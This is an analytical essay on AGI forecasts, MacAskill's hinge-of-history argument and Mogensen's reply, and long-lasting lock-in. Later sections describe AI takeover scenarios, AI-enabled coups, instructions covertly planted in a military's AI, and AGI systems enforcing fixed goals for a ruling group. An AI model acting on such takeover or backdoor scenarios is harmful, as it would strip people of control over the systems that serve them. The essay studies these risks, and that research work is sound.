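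Others lengthened their forecasts for a time. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) concluded that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough that put progress ahead of existing trends. It judged models unlikely to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. That may still prove correct, since on the present trend models reach this level only in the second half of 2028. Greenblatt, who wrote the post, could therefore have been right about task length and still have underestimated the speed-up in research.

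The AI Futures Project's own forecasters named other possible causes of delay in its August 2026 update. Lifland allowed extra time in case companies run short of good training data and cannot fully rely on AI-generated data. Brendan Halstead suggested that AI might be technically able to do all the coding before companies can trust it enough to depend on it. He gave full automation of coding a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, both lower than the model's figures. So three months before he signed the November forecast, he put 20% on the first half of the 2030s and 20% on later dates or never.

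Someone who expects the decisive years to come around 2045 has time to train for ten years, change direction and train again. She would lose a lot if she treated 2030 as a deadline and, for example, gave up a degree or emptied her pension fund.

### Slow diffusion

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did, and that the date of AGI is the wrong thing to watch. New methods have to become products, people have to learn to use the products, and organisations then have to change how they work, and each step can only happen so fast.

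The last step in adopting a new technology, reorganizing work around it, takes longest, as it did with electricity. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor around the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay with AI, especially where mistakes can kill people and regulators demand proof of safety.

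Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, said people were beginning to notice the enormous real-world inertia that would delay complete social change. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) relayed his remark from a *Guardian* article.

Figures on adoption give this view some support. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of US firms telling the Census Bureau they use AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, six percentage points a year, four firms in five would use AI by about 2036. They may reach that share sooner, because new technologies usually spread faster in the middle of their adoption than at the start. But firms can use AI for years before they reorganise their work around it. McKinsey's 2026 survey found that 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding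 their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

Naam found short task lengths in real research at OpenAI and Google, which also fits this view. He used little or no data from Anthropic because the company had not published comparable detail. The 2027 forecasts depend mainly on Anthropic, so the two sides are partly describing different companies. If Anthropic published the length of tasks its models complete in everyday research, readers could tell whether the company is ahead or whether METR's measures overstate what AI can do.

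Slow adoption by hospitals and insurers would not necessarily slow an intelligence explosion. An AI company can use a new model on its own code the day training ends, without retraining doctors or waiting for a regulator's approval. Armies and intelligence agencies may also adopt AI faster than ordinary firms if they fear a rival. A few organisations could then determine who controls the most powerful systems before most offices had changed much. The normal-technology view is more convincing about employment, wages and output, because these depend on thousands of separate firms.

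If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people making decisions now face no single deadline. They could correct mistakes as AI spreads, and institutions that cope well with many kinds of shock would be worth more than a position timed for one particular year. Savings would still be useful, but mostly as protection against a slow and uneven loss of work.

### Forecasts and what they measure

Published median forecasts range from 2027 to 2116. Some come from the forecasting website Metaculus, where anyone can enter a prediction. Others come from panels of AI experts and superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute questioned in April and May 2026. The research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of academic AI researchers in 2023, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports two medians from that survey.

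| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event and definition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company prefers automated researchers alone to the best human team without AI | 2027, if nobody slows development |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes a Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and plays an old video game | August 2028 |
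| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI: one system passes a harder Turing test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
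| Erdil | April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | About 2045 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

Wording greatly affected the answers to the AI Impacts survey. The researchers' median forecasts for when machines will beat people at every task and when they will be able to do every occupation are 69 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that answers also varied greatly depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year in which it would reach a given probability. The forecasts for Metaculus's two questions are only four years apart, although the harder one requires a robot that can build a model car.

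The Forecasting Research Institute's panels expect AGI about twenty years later than the AI Futures Project does. Definitions cannot explain the gap, because the panels' AGI only has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile, which is easier than beating the top experts in the world. Timing explains part of it, since the panels answered about six months before METR's report. The forecasts also rest on different assumptions. Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown, while the panels assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert thought that 80% likely, so the experts' median of 2050 implies only about a 40% chance (half of 80%) of AGI by that year. Even allowing for these differences, the forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve.

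Only one median in the table falls in the 2030s, so the forecasters' central dates give little support for planning specifically around that decade. However, a forecaster whose median is 2028 or 2045 may still think the transition quite likely to happen in the 2030s.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Recent forecasts of AI capability have mostly been too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts did better, and Todd's own forecasts were also too low. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who expected what they promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

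This record is a reason to move the panels' dates of 2047 and 2050 earlier, but eighteen months of benchmarks and revenue are weak evidence of how long the last, hardest parts of professional work will take. The company leaders also made bolder predictions than those about the next six months. According to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned the company's forecast into a testable claim and gave it about a 6% chance.

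In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) of the AI Futures Project found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the group's own scenario, *AI 2027*. At that pace, the intelligence explosion that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%, and by August the group's estimate was 70–90%.

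The November claim that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario is consistent with those grades, because it concerns one measure and the grades combine many. But in August, the AI Futures Project had found that its estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research were lagging unusually far behind the scenario. The measure that was furthest behind is now ahead, largely because of one new report. Forecasters had probably been measuring this speedup badly, and may still be, though it is also possible that AI research changed remarkably in three months.

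The group's dates have moved often. In January 2026, newspapers reported that it now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, replied that the coverage contained substantial errors. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's programmers was late 2029 at the time. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he had moved it to mid-2028 by April. Lifland's median for the more demanding superhuman researcher then went from about 2030 to 2027 in November. Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something, but a date that moves by three years after one report is a poor basis for an irreversible decision.

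Political forecasts have fared worse. In 2021, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of AI's future. He correctly foresaw chatbots, models that reason in written notes, and agents. But Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that most of his political, geopolitical and cultural predictions failed. *AI 2027* similarly erred in predicting that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026. Nardo argues that politics now matters more to how AI will go, so people who earned their reputations by extending technical trends may have less of an advantage.

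### A slowdown or a war over Taiwan

The two political events most likely to change the dates are a deliberate slowdown and a war over Taiwan. Several leading companies have called for a slowdown, and the AI Futures Project wants one that ends in an international agreement.

A slowdown's effect on when AGI arrives would depend on what it restricted. Governments might, for example, stop companies from training more powerful models for two years but let them keep buying chips. If total compute kept tripling every year, companies would have nine times as much when the ban ended and could quickly recover some of the lost time. A limit on chips would have a more lasting effect, because it would also limit how many experiments researchers could run. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed controlling the pace of AI development by reallocating compute.

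A war or blockade could impose a limit on chips that nobody had agreed to. TSMC's most advanced factories are in Taiwan. Companies would keep the chips they already had, but their compute would stop growing or grow very slowly. Effective compute now grows about twelvefold a year. With efficiency gains alone, which triple it, the same improvement would take

ln 12 / ln 3 ≈ 2.3 years.

The true delay would probably be longer, since algorithmic progress also depends on more compute for experiments. New factories elsewhere would take years to build. If the war came after AI had taken over AI research, existing chips might be enough to sustain progress, and the delay could be much shorter. Governments at war might also move chips from consumer services to military AI projects, so a national programme could keep advancing while the wider industry slowed down.

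No one can forecast the date of either event well, which favours plans that work across a range of years. *Quickly, There's No Time* rejects any plan that needs more time than 2027 may allow, and any plan that assumes 2027 and has no fallback. Few individual plans can meet both conditions. For example, a civil servant who will reach a senior post in 2032 would arrive too late in Todd's fast scenario but could still act during part of his medium one. If a pause delayed AI by three years, she might also be in time for some versions of the fast scenario.

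## The argument from base rates that our time is not special

MacAskill's best-known argument against the view that the present is decisive starts from the number of people who may ever live. If that number is vast, hardly anyone can be among the most influential people in history, so any particular person is very unlikely to be one of them. He thinks the arguments about AI are not strong enough to overcome that improbability. If he is right, this counts against any claim that the 2030s are decisive, however well supported AGI forecasts seem.

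### A random member of everyone who will ever live

MacAskill examines the claim that we are among the very most influential people ever, in a civilisation that will one day spread to the stars. He suggests taking "the very most influential" to mean the top million. He derives the prior, the probability we should give the claim before looking at specific evidence, from Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, which says you should reason as if you were a random member of the population. If m people out of n have some property, your prior probability of having it is m/n. For example, a Scot who knows nothing about her own sense of humour should assume a 100 in 5.4 million chance that she is among the hundred funniest people in Scotland.

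Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. With a billion people per century, far fewer than today, that makes 10^16 people to come. If humans settled 0.1% of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars just as densely, the total would be about 10^24. The prior probability of being among the million most influential would then be

10^6 / 10^24 = 10^−18,

roughly the chance of drawing three royal flushes in a row. The exact population matters little to the argument. With only a hundred trillion people to come, the prior is still 1 in 100 million.

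Evidence can raise a low prior. By Bayes' rule,

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor,

where the Bayes factor is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Moving from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a factor of about 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance gives a factor of around 3, and some statisticians call 100 decisive. MacAskill saw only informal arguments for the time of perils and value lock-in, which few outsiders had examined closely, and doubted that they deserved much more weight than one good trial.

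The strengths of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so about fifteen such trials would be enough if they all agreed. But the arguments for a decisive 2030s are far from independent, because most of them rely on the same few trends in AI.

The prior also depends on whether one counts years or people. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, deBoer counts years. A lifetime of 100 years covers 0.033% of the 300,000 years that humans have existed (he prints ten times that figure), so it probably misses the most important period. But the people alive now are about 8% of the roughly 100 billion who have ever lived. Counting people instead of years makes it more than 200 times as likely that we live at the most important moment so far.

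### Why the conclusion looks suspicious

People often rightly believe things that had a tiny prior probability. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10^68, yet someone who deals the cards face up should still believe the order she sees. If the cards are in perfect order, from the two to the ace of each suit, she should suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the belief that we live at the hinge of history is suspicious in the same way, because bad reasoning would explain why people hold the belief much better than its being true would.

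Suppose that one person in 100 million is among the most influential, and that one ordinary person in a thousand wrongly believes she is. Among 100 million people there would be one correct believer and about 100,000 mistaken ones. A believer should think she is the correct one only if she has evidence that the mistaken ones would lack.

We have good reasons to expect such mistakes. We can see the importance of present events more easily than that of future events involving technologies we cannot imagine. People who want the world to take extinction more seriously, including MacAskill, also have a motive to overstate present dangers.

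His historical example is Li Si, who advised the ruler of the Chinese state of Qin in the third century BC. Li Si urged him to destroy the rival states at once, calling this "the one moment in ten thousand ages". He warned that if the ruler delayed, the rivals would unite and nobody could ever conquer them. Qin did unify China, and imperial rule lasted, with interruptions, for some two thousand years, so Li Si was partly right about the importance of his time. But the opportunity was not unique, because the Qin empire collapsed after about fifteen years and the Han dynasty soon reunited the country.

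### Mogensen's correction

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill has changed the claim. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will survive and spread through the galaxy. If we knew that version to be true, reducing the risk of extinction would not be urgent, whereas Parfit called the present decisive because our survival is in doubt. Mogensen therefore assumes only that the *expected* size of the future population is astronomical, which someone who fears extinction can accept.

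This changes the prior enormously. Let N be the number of people who are alive now or will live later, in millions. If we knew N, the prior probability of being among the million most influential of them would be 1/N. Since we don't, we have to average 1/N over all the possible values:

prior = Σ Pr(N = n) × (1/n) = E(1/N).

The calculation should use E(1/N), which depends mainly on the smaller possible populations. Working out the expected population first and then dividing gives 1/E(N), which is different because huge populations dominate E(N) even if they are unlikely.

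Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. In that case N is 7,700, so

E(1/N) ≥ 0.1 × 1/7,700 = 1/77,000.

If the other 90% of the probability is on a future with 10^24 people, 1/E(N) is about 10^−18, which is more than ten trillion times smaller than 1 in 77,000. Starting from 1 in 77,000, a Bayes factor of about 8,600 would raise the probability to 1 in 10. That is still a lot of evidence, but the factor is about a thousandth of the one MacAskill asks for.

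The correction strengthens the case for a time of perils much more than the case for value lock-in. Almost all of the 1 in 77,000 comes from the possibility that nobody follows us, in which case the million most influential people only have to be more influential than others alive today. If 10^24 people are still to come, the prior remains 10^−18, so someone who thinks that AI will lock in the values of trillions of descendants still has to start from MacAskill's original number.

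The result also depends on the 10% figure, which would already mean that our generation is in serious danger. With a 0.1% chance, the same calculation gives about 1 in 7.7 million.

### Being early

Another reply works even if the future is certain to be long. If 10^24 people will live, the prior probability of being among the first 100 billion or so is 10^−13. Most of the improbability of living in the most influential century comes from being this early, which anyone who expects so many descendants already accepts. Roughly a tenth of all the people who have lived so far are alive today, so living in the most influential century is only about ten times as surprising as living this early.

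Suppose we give a 10% chance that the most influential century is an early one, and spread that chance over the early centuries according to how many people lived in them. Our century then gets about a tenth of that chance, or 1%. The 10% is invented, but the calculation shows that the disagreement is about how likely early periods are to be influential. We can look for evidence about that.

Someone could deny that we are early in human history. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, our position in history is evidence that humanity will end soon, because we are much more likely to be among the first 100 billion people if only 200 billion will ever live than if 10^24 will. Philosophers call this the doomsday argument. MacAskill avoids it by also accepting the self-indication assumption, under which your own existence is evidence for hypotheses with more people, and the two effects cancel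 out. He argues that whether we are among the most influential people is a further question. It is, but he has already accepted that we are extraordinarily early, and accepting that we are also among the most influential is a much smaller step.

Toby Ord proposed using a prior that accounts for how early we live. MacAskill objects that the answer then depends heavily on which group of people one chooses, and that Ord's method would have predicted that the most influential people lived long ago. MacAskill prefers to treat the special features of early periods as evidence instead.

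One such feature is that everyone lives on a single planet. One disaster could reach us all, each person's resources are a large share of humanity's total, and anyone can contact almost anyone else instantly, whereas in a galactic civilisation a message to the nearest star would take four years. MacAskill thinks this should greatly raise our estimate of how influential we are, but he also sees limits to the argument. The yearly risk of a major asteroid impact is only about one in 100 million, and a misaligned superintelligence that could destroy people on one planet could probably do so on two. People may also remain mostly on Earth for thousands of years, in which case living on one planet would not set the 2030s apart from the 2330s.

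### Growth that cannot last

MacAskill considers the present speed of growth the strongest argument on the other side. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, gives the best-known version. If the world economy grows by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it will multiply by

1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70.

The Milky Way probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time. Each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's entire world economy. Growth at this rate can therefore continue for about 80 more centuries at most, unless collapses interrupt it. That probably makes ours one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time.

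New technologies accompany growth, so if certain inventions settle how the future goes, humanity is more likely to make them when growth is fast. MacAskill remarks that if you think there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually high growth, you should give at least a 10% chance to its falling within the 10,000 years around us. Those years contain 1,000 decades. If each is equally likely, a 10% chance for the whole period gives the 2030s a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the most influential decade. That is still very unlikely, though it is 10,000 times the 1 in 100 million chance for a random decade in the next billion years.

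In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky reports that a common reaction to his essay is to tell him to call back in a few thousand years. He answers that he tries to look at history as an observer billions of years old would, for whom present growth has only just begun. That perspective is useful for comparing our era with the rest of time, but of little use for deciding whether to act in 2033 or leave money for 2133.

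Karnofsky thinks growth may also stagnate, collapse or explode. Explosive growth would reach the same physical limits much sooner, within about 250 years if the economy doubled every year and within 20 if it doubled every month. Most of the growth that ever happens could then fit into a lifetime. But placing the start of that lifetime in the 2030s requires evidence about AI, because the number of atoms in the galaxy doesn't show when explosive growth would begin.

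Fast growth may also make people less influential. MacAskill notes that long-term projects are easier to plan in a stable world, where few others attempt them. In a period of rapid change, nobody can predict which technologies will affect a plan. If AI transforms the world in a few years, the decade may be pivotal but offer little influence even to people who prepared early.

### Whether later people will always do more good

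MacAskill's second argument, which does not depend on the prior, is that influentialness has risen as people have learned more, and he expects it to keep rising. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that mice arose from piles of straw. She could not have known how long humanity might last, or done anything about an asteroid. She probably also thought that slavery was natural and that torturing heretics was just. MacAskill thinks it would have been better for her to leave her money to us than to spend it on what she thought was good.

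We are also better placed than people were in 1970, though by a smaller margin. Scientists had not yet described nuclear winter, and there was little anyone could do about risks from AI. Today we still don't know how well civilisation would recover from a catastrophe, or how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous value. If future generations learn these things, they will spend resources better than we can. MacAskill's argument still allows for spending at some point, because learning will eventually slow and each generation has less future left to influence.

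Mogensen doubts that the trend supports saving at all. Suppose that a unit of resources spent directly did 1 unit of good in 1600, 10 in 1920 and 100 today, and that saving and investing it would have done as much good at each date. Spending has become a hundred times more valuable, but saving today is still no better than spending. To decide whether to save, we have to compare the two at each date, whereas MacAskill tracks only the value of spending.

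The line between investing and spending is also unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting other altruists as investment, but he treats changing a society's values, for example through religious institutions, as a possible way for people in 1600 to have had direct influence, and recruiting altruists changes values too. Defining investment as any use of resources for a distant result would make nearly everything a longtermist does investment, leaving her no choice between investing and spending. Anyone preparing for the 2030s faces the same ambiguity. A donor who pays to train AI safety researchers in 2027, hoping they will do vital work in 2033, could describe her gift as either investment or spending.

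Mogensen adds that MacAskill's two arguments are in tension. If influence has been rising, we are already more influential than anyone before us. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the self-sampling assumption gives at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being among the million most influential of them. MacAskill accepts this improbable conclusion about the past on fairly ordinary evidence, but asks for extraordinary evidence for a similar conclusion about the future.

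Some of the apparent moral progress may be an illusion. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* expresses some sympathy for the idea that values merely follow fashion, so that societies close to our own seem better because their values are more like ours. If so, the people of 2226 may use money we leave them for purposes we would reject.

Knowledge also can't help people influence the decisive event after it has happened. The growth of knowledge therefore favours the years just before the event, when people know the most and can still change the outcome.

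### One decade against its neighbours

Someone deciding whether to spend or save cannot pass anything back to 1600, and probably cannot pass much on to people a million years from now, so the relevant comparison is between the present and the times her resources can reach. MacAskill accepts this and considers a narrower claim, that we are among the most influential people of the next thousand years. He still finds it unlikely, because living on one planet and in a period of fast growth would make the next few centuries about as influential as today.

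The restriction nevertheless leaves the prior with very little force. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* supposes that the best time to spend is some 20-year period in the next thousand years. The chance that we are in it now is then 1 in 50, which is low enough to justify scepticism but high enough that ordinary evidence could easily overcome it.

The same arithmetic applies to decades, as in the earlier example of one decisive decade in 400 years. The prior for the 2030s depends only on the length of the period.

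| Period containing the one decisive decade | Prior for the 2030s | Bayes factor needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| The next 80 years | 1 in 8 | 7 |
| The next 400 years | 1 in 40 | 39 |
| The next 1,000 years | 1 in 100 | 99 |
| The next billion years | 1 in 100 million | About 100 million |

For someone whose savings or career could matter until about 2100, the evidence has to favour the 2030s by a factor of seven. The evidence must be stronger for a longer horizon, and MacAskill warns against ruling out a longer horizon too quickly, because even a small chance of passing on a fortune to the much more distant future could have great expected value.

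The base rate does not favour either the 2030s or the 2040s, because both decades start with the same prior. Even evidence weaker than one significant trial can then favour one of them. If AI companies' inputs grow more slowly after 2030, as Todd expects, the yearly chance of reaching AGI might fall from 10% to 4%, as in the earlier invented example. A year before the slowdown would then be two and a half times as likely to bring AGI as a year after it.

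MacAskill's warnings about bias still apply. The nearest decade is always the easiest to imagine, and people who work on AI may want others to treat it as urgent. The forecasts can also move by several years after a single report, so a twofold or threefold difference between neighbouring decades could easily disappear. The base-rate argument is a good reason not to be confident that the 2030s will be pivotal, though it gives no reason to prefer the 2040s.

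### What MacAskill has said since 2025

In a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours asked MacAskill about his earlier scepticism. He contrasted the "outside view", on which we are very unlikely to live at a crucial moment and should expect broad historical trends to continue, with the "inside view", which involves studying what drives those trends. Some people used the inside view in early 2020, when they took the exponential spread of the coronavirus seriously. MacAskill had been comparing the two informally since 2017, and thought that the inside view had made better predictions about the pandemic, solar power and AI.

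He also thought the evidence about AI had become much stronger. Models were doing well on tests of machine-learning research, and the growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency was well documented. He concluded that "the next five or 10 years really are a special time", because AI can grow from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one only once.

In that answer, he did not call the low prior a mistake or respond to Mogensen's objections. He appears to have decided that other considerations outweigh the argument, without withdrawing it. The track record he relies on is informal, as he admitted, and people remember successful predictions more easily than failed ones. His examples also concern how fast things change over a few years, which is easier to check than whether those changes will matter in a thousand years. He acknowledged that superforecasters did not share many of his views,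 though they have since underestimated AI progress more than the experts did.

His view has since changed considerably. In August 2025, in a post for Forethought, the research group where he works, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over 1 in 3. If such an explosion would make its decade decisive, going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 3 requires a Bayes factor of about 50, which is demanding but far below the millions he once asked for. In February 2026 he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the character of AI models was among the most important and neglected influences on how the transition to superintelligence would go.

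In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he expects the variance in the future's value, meaning the spread between how well and how badly it might go, to shrink by about a third this century. That is far more than one century's share of a billion years, but it still leaves two thirds of the variance for later generations to settle. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover, such as institutions that AGI enforces and rulers who never die, so the estimate depends on whether such arrangements could last.

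## Whether the outcome of a few years could last for millennia

The effects of most decades fade, and if those of the 2030s do too, the decade could transform daily life without affecting the long-term future. Some longtermists expect the effects of nearly everything we do to "wash out" in this way, with the exception of extinction. They conclude that people who care about the distant future should help humanity survive rather than try to influence what kind of civilisation it becomes. MacAskill argues against them in his essay for Forethought. He looks for events that could easily go another way, would have effects lasting a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and would change how good we should expect the future to be.

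Lasting that long is hard. If the yearly chance of collapse never changes, an arrangement has an even chance of surviving T years only when that chance is about

ln 2 / T.

For an outcome to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, its chance of ending in any given year can be no more than about 1 in 1,400. For a million years, the limit is about 1 in 1.4 million. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years and the Aztec empire about a century.

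*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. MacAskill prefers this to definitions that require the arrangement to be impossible to change, because in the cases that worry him most, the rulers could change it but never do. The definition also covers outcomes that keep changing. If the United States came to dominate the world after the invention of superintelligence (AI far smarter than people), its form of government might change many times, but the long-run future could still differ greatly from one in which China had become dominant instead.

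### A century of technology in ten years

Several such events might happen close together because AI could speed up technological change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes the century after 1925 compressed into a decade. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Manhattan Project begins three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban Missile Crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". People would not think any faster in such a decade, and elections and treaty negotiations would take about as long as before.

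The argument that this could really happen starts from the growth of research labour. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The computing power available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold, so the research labour that AI could supply grows by a factor of

2.5 × 10 = 25

each year. This makes little difference while AI does only a small part of the world's research. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, the total starts to grow at AI's rate.

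Progress would grow more slowly than effort, because discoveries get harder and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade needs at least a 600-fold increase in research effort over that decade. They then assume that the real requirement is 10,000-fold, because laboratories and physical experiments would not expand as fast as AI. In their conservative scenario, companies can no longer increase training compute and AI does not set off a self-sustaining software loop. Efficiency still improves 2.5-fold a year and the compute for running AI doubles, which over ten years gives

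(2.5 × 2)^10 ≈ 10 million.

That leaves a wide margin, but slower efficiency gains would eliminate it. Todd expects compute growth to fall to about 1.5-fold a year. If efficiency gains slowed to the same rate, research effort would grow by (1.5 × 1.5)^10, or about 3,300-fold, which passes the 600-fold test but not the 10,000-fold one. The decade in this calculation also begins only when AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought this likely within two decades, so their accelerated decade could just as well be the 2040s.

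### Extinction and AI takeover

Extinction needs no special mechanism to make it last, but MacAskill thinks its long-term importance is less obvious than it looks. If humans died out and most other mammals did not, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth. If none did, he gives aliens about an even chance of one day settling our part of the universe. Treating both chances as 50%, the probability that nobody replaces us is

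0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

If a replacement civilisation would be as good as ours, preventing extinction does only a quarter of the long-term good it would do if nobody could replace us. That fraction is a guess, but when the case for preventing extinction rests on the distant future alone, it partly depends on a judgement about which civilisation would be better.

The case against AI takeover depends on that judgement even more. AI systems that disempowered or killed us would probably build a growing civilisation of their own, so a takeover is bad for the long-term future only if their civilisation would be worse than ours. Most people think it would be. But anyone willing to make that comparison can no longer claim that people can predictably affect only whether there is a future, not how good it is. MacAskill sees no strong reason to accept that comparison but refuse to compare a future under American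 dominance with one under Chinese dominance.

An AI takeover would last only if the AI systems kept humans from regaining control and settled conflicts among themselves. People without weapons, factories or better machines would have little chance of reversing it. The outcome could still change if the systems' goals changed.

### Seizing power without soldiers

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse his orders. Suppose that a coup requires the silence of 1,000 people, each of whom has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is

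0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004.

If AI does most of the work and only ten people need to know, the chance is about 90%. This calculation assumes that conspirators decide independently. Real ones influence one another, but a plot is still clearly safer with fewer people in it.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways this might happen. A head of government could replace the army and police with drones and robots that obey only him. An employee of the company that builds a military's AI could hide instructions in it, or a foreign enemy could hack it and take control. If robots can build more robots quickly, a leading company might build an army from scratch.

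Hadshar also thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In an interview written up by Zershaaneh Qureshi, she points out that checks and balances developed over centuries to restrain people who work at human speed. A group with a vast AI workforce might get around them. For example, a court that takes a year to rule on an emergency decree offers little protection if the government can rebuild the civil service in a month.

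Nobody is close to such control today. No country earns more than a quarter of world output, no company earns as much as 1%, and more than two billion people live in electoral democracies (Hadshar 2025, *Extreme power concentration*). To dominate, one group would have to widen its lead dramatically. An intelligence explosion could do this even if every competitor followed the same path of growth. If capabilities double every year, a group six months ahead of its rival is 1.4 times as capable, but if they double every month, it is 64 times as capable. With slower growth, or with several companies only weeks apart, nobody gains a decisive lead.

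Governments could reduce the danger by spreading data centres across democratic countries, and companies could train AI to refuse to help with a seizure of power. But Hadshar notes in her 80,000 Hours profile that people in authority might remove these safeguards when they became inconvenient. She thinks it is unclear how hard the problem is to solve.

A ruler who takes power in a coup may not keep it, because AI soldiers protect him from mutiny but he can still die, lose a war or change his mind. Longer life alone might add little to his rule. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. MacAskill imagines a more durable regime, in which Stalin uploads his mind, or trains an AI that closely imitates him, and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Only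 an outside power could then remove him, because his successors would not disagree with him and his subordinates would not betray him.

### Institutions that AI preserves

Finnveden and colleagues make the most detailed case that an institution could keep pursuing the same goals for millions of years. It would have to store those goals without errors, act on them faithfully and defend itself. They say AGI would make all three possible but do not claim that anyone is likely to create such an institution.

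In MacAskill's version, a country or alliance that dominates the world writes a constitution and trains an AGI to enforce it. The AGI controls the military and police systems and stops anyone from building other AGIs that are not loyal to the constitution. Its operators store copies of the original in several places and periodically reload it to check whether later versions still agree with it, much as if the US Supreme Court could bring back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

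Storing the goals is the easy part, because a computer can keep several copies and restore whatever most of them agree on. If each copy has a 1% chance of being corrupted before the next check, the chance that most are wrong is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies, 1 in 100,000 with five, and 1 in 2 billion with eleven. This works only if the errors are independent, so the copies have to be far enough apart that one earthquake or meteor cannot destroy them all.

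Keeping an AGI faithful to its goals is harder because it has to learn in order to deal with new situations, and learning may alter its values, as it often does in people. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting up an unaltered copy for every important decision and telling it only what it needs to know. The institution could also give several copies different information, then have them debate and vote. Voting corrects for random changes in individual copies, but it cannot help if a new argument persuades all of them. A sufficiently cautious institution could keep its AI systems away from such arguments, and in the extreme case halt philosophy or even technological progress.

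Such an institution might last a very long time on Earth, but if it stopped technological progress too early, it could not leave before the planet became uninhabitable. Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and defence solid and the one about faithfulness less certain. Setting aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. But they assume that people can make an AGI pursue exactly the goals they choose. Nobody has solved this problem, known as alignment. If AI keeps improving and nobody ever solves it, the likely result is an AI takeover rather than a return to ordinary politics.

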